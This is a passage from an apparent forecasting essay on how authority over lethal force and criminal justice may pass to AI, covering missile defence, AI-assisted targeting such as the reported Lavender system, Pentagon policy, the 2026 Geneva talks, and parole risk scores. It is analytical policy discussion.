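### Missiles and people

If a ship's radar detects a sea-skimming missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres a second, the crew has 67 seconds before it arrives. At three times that speed, they have 22 seconds. If eight of these faster missiles come together, the crew has less than three seconds for each, and no law can give them more time. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, can therefore find, track and fire at incoming missiles without waiting for approval.

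A sailor who watches such a weapon can usually switch it off, so it is formally level 2, but the sailor may not have time to do so. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their crews had learned to trust the software. Missile defence has the highest score in the forecast but only a 35% chance of a recorded handover by 2028. This is because armed forces have good reason to retain a supervisor with an off switch and to keep their records secret.

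Choosing people as targets is much harder to hand over to AI than shooting down missiles, partly because mistakes make up more of the target list when real targets are rare. Almost anything that flies at a warship at 900 metres a second is a missile. But if 100 of the 10,000 men in a town are fighters, software that correctly classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians will flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so 84% of the men on its list will be civilians. It may also be impossible to establish who the dead were after a strike, and the army that fired often does the counting. Unlike a missile, a soldier can stop being a lawful target by surrendering or being wounded.

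Adversaries still push armies towards autonomy. A drone that needs its operator's approval to attack cannot do so once the enemy jams its radio link, so developers build drones that can finish an attack alone after a person has picked the target. The next step is a drone that picks its own target, and each side in a war wants to have one before the other does.

Real authority can pass to AI before any of that happens. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told him they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, the software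 chose most of the targets even though a human approved every strike.

American policy doesn't forbid autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which needn't mean a person approves each shot. It also makes the same distinction as the forecast, waiving an extra review by senior officials for some weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, provided they don't select people as targets.

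On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, and nobody has decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A treaty is therefore very unlikely to restrain anyone before the end of 2028.

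The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for it to begin operating. The command will make it easier to buy and deploy drones in large numbers, even if it doesn't let them choose whom to kill. An operator who has to approve hundreds of targets will spend less time on each.

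The forecast for human targets rises from 3% to 15% mostly because of jamming and the number of drones. A long war between capable armies would push it well above 15%. Officers' wish to control their own weapons lowers the forecast, since a drone that attacks the wrong people can also attack its own side.

### Sentencing and parole

Decisions about prison sentences and parole will be handed to AI last. They face the same obstacles as bail, and it is even harder to measure whether a sentence was right. Consent could justify letting a machine settle an invoice, but it means little from someone who faces prison whatever they choose.

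Software may still gain influence over criminal sentences while judges keep the final say. If judges in China usually choose a sentence within the range the 206 System proposes, that range does much to determine the sentence. This possibility accounts for most of the 8% in brackets for 2032.

Parole decisions are more likely than court decisions to be handed to AI sooner than expected. Parole boards have less protection than courts, and prisoners have few allies, as Louisiana showed when it let a risk score rule people out for parole. If the legislature of a large country passed a similar law, a machine could make most of that country's parole refusals.
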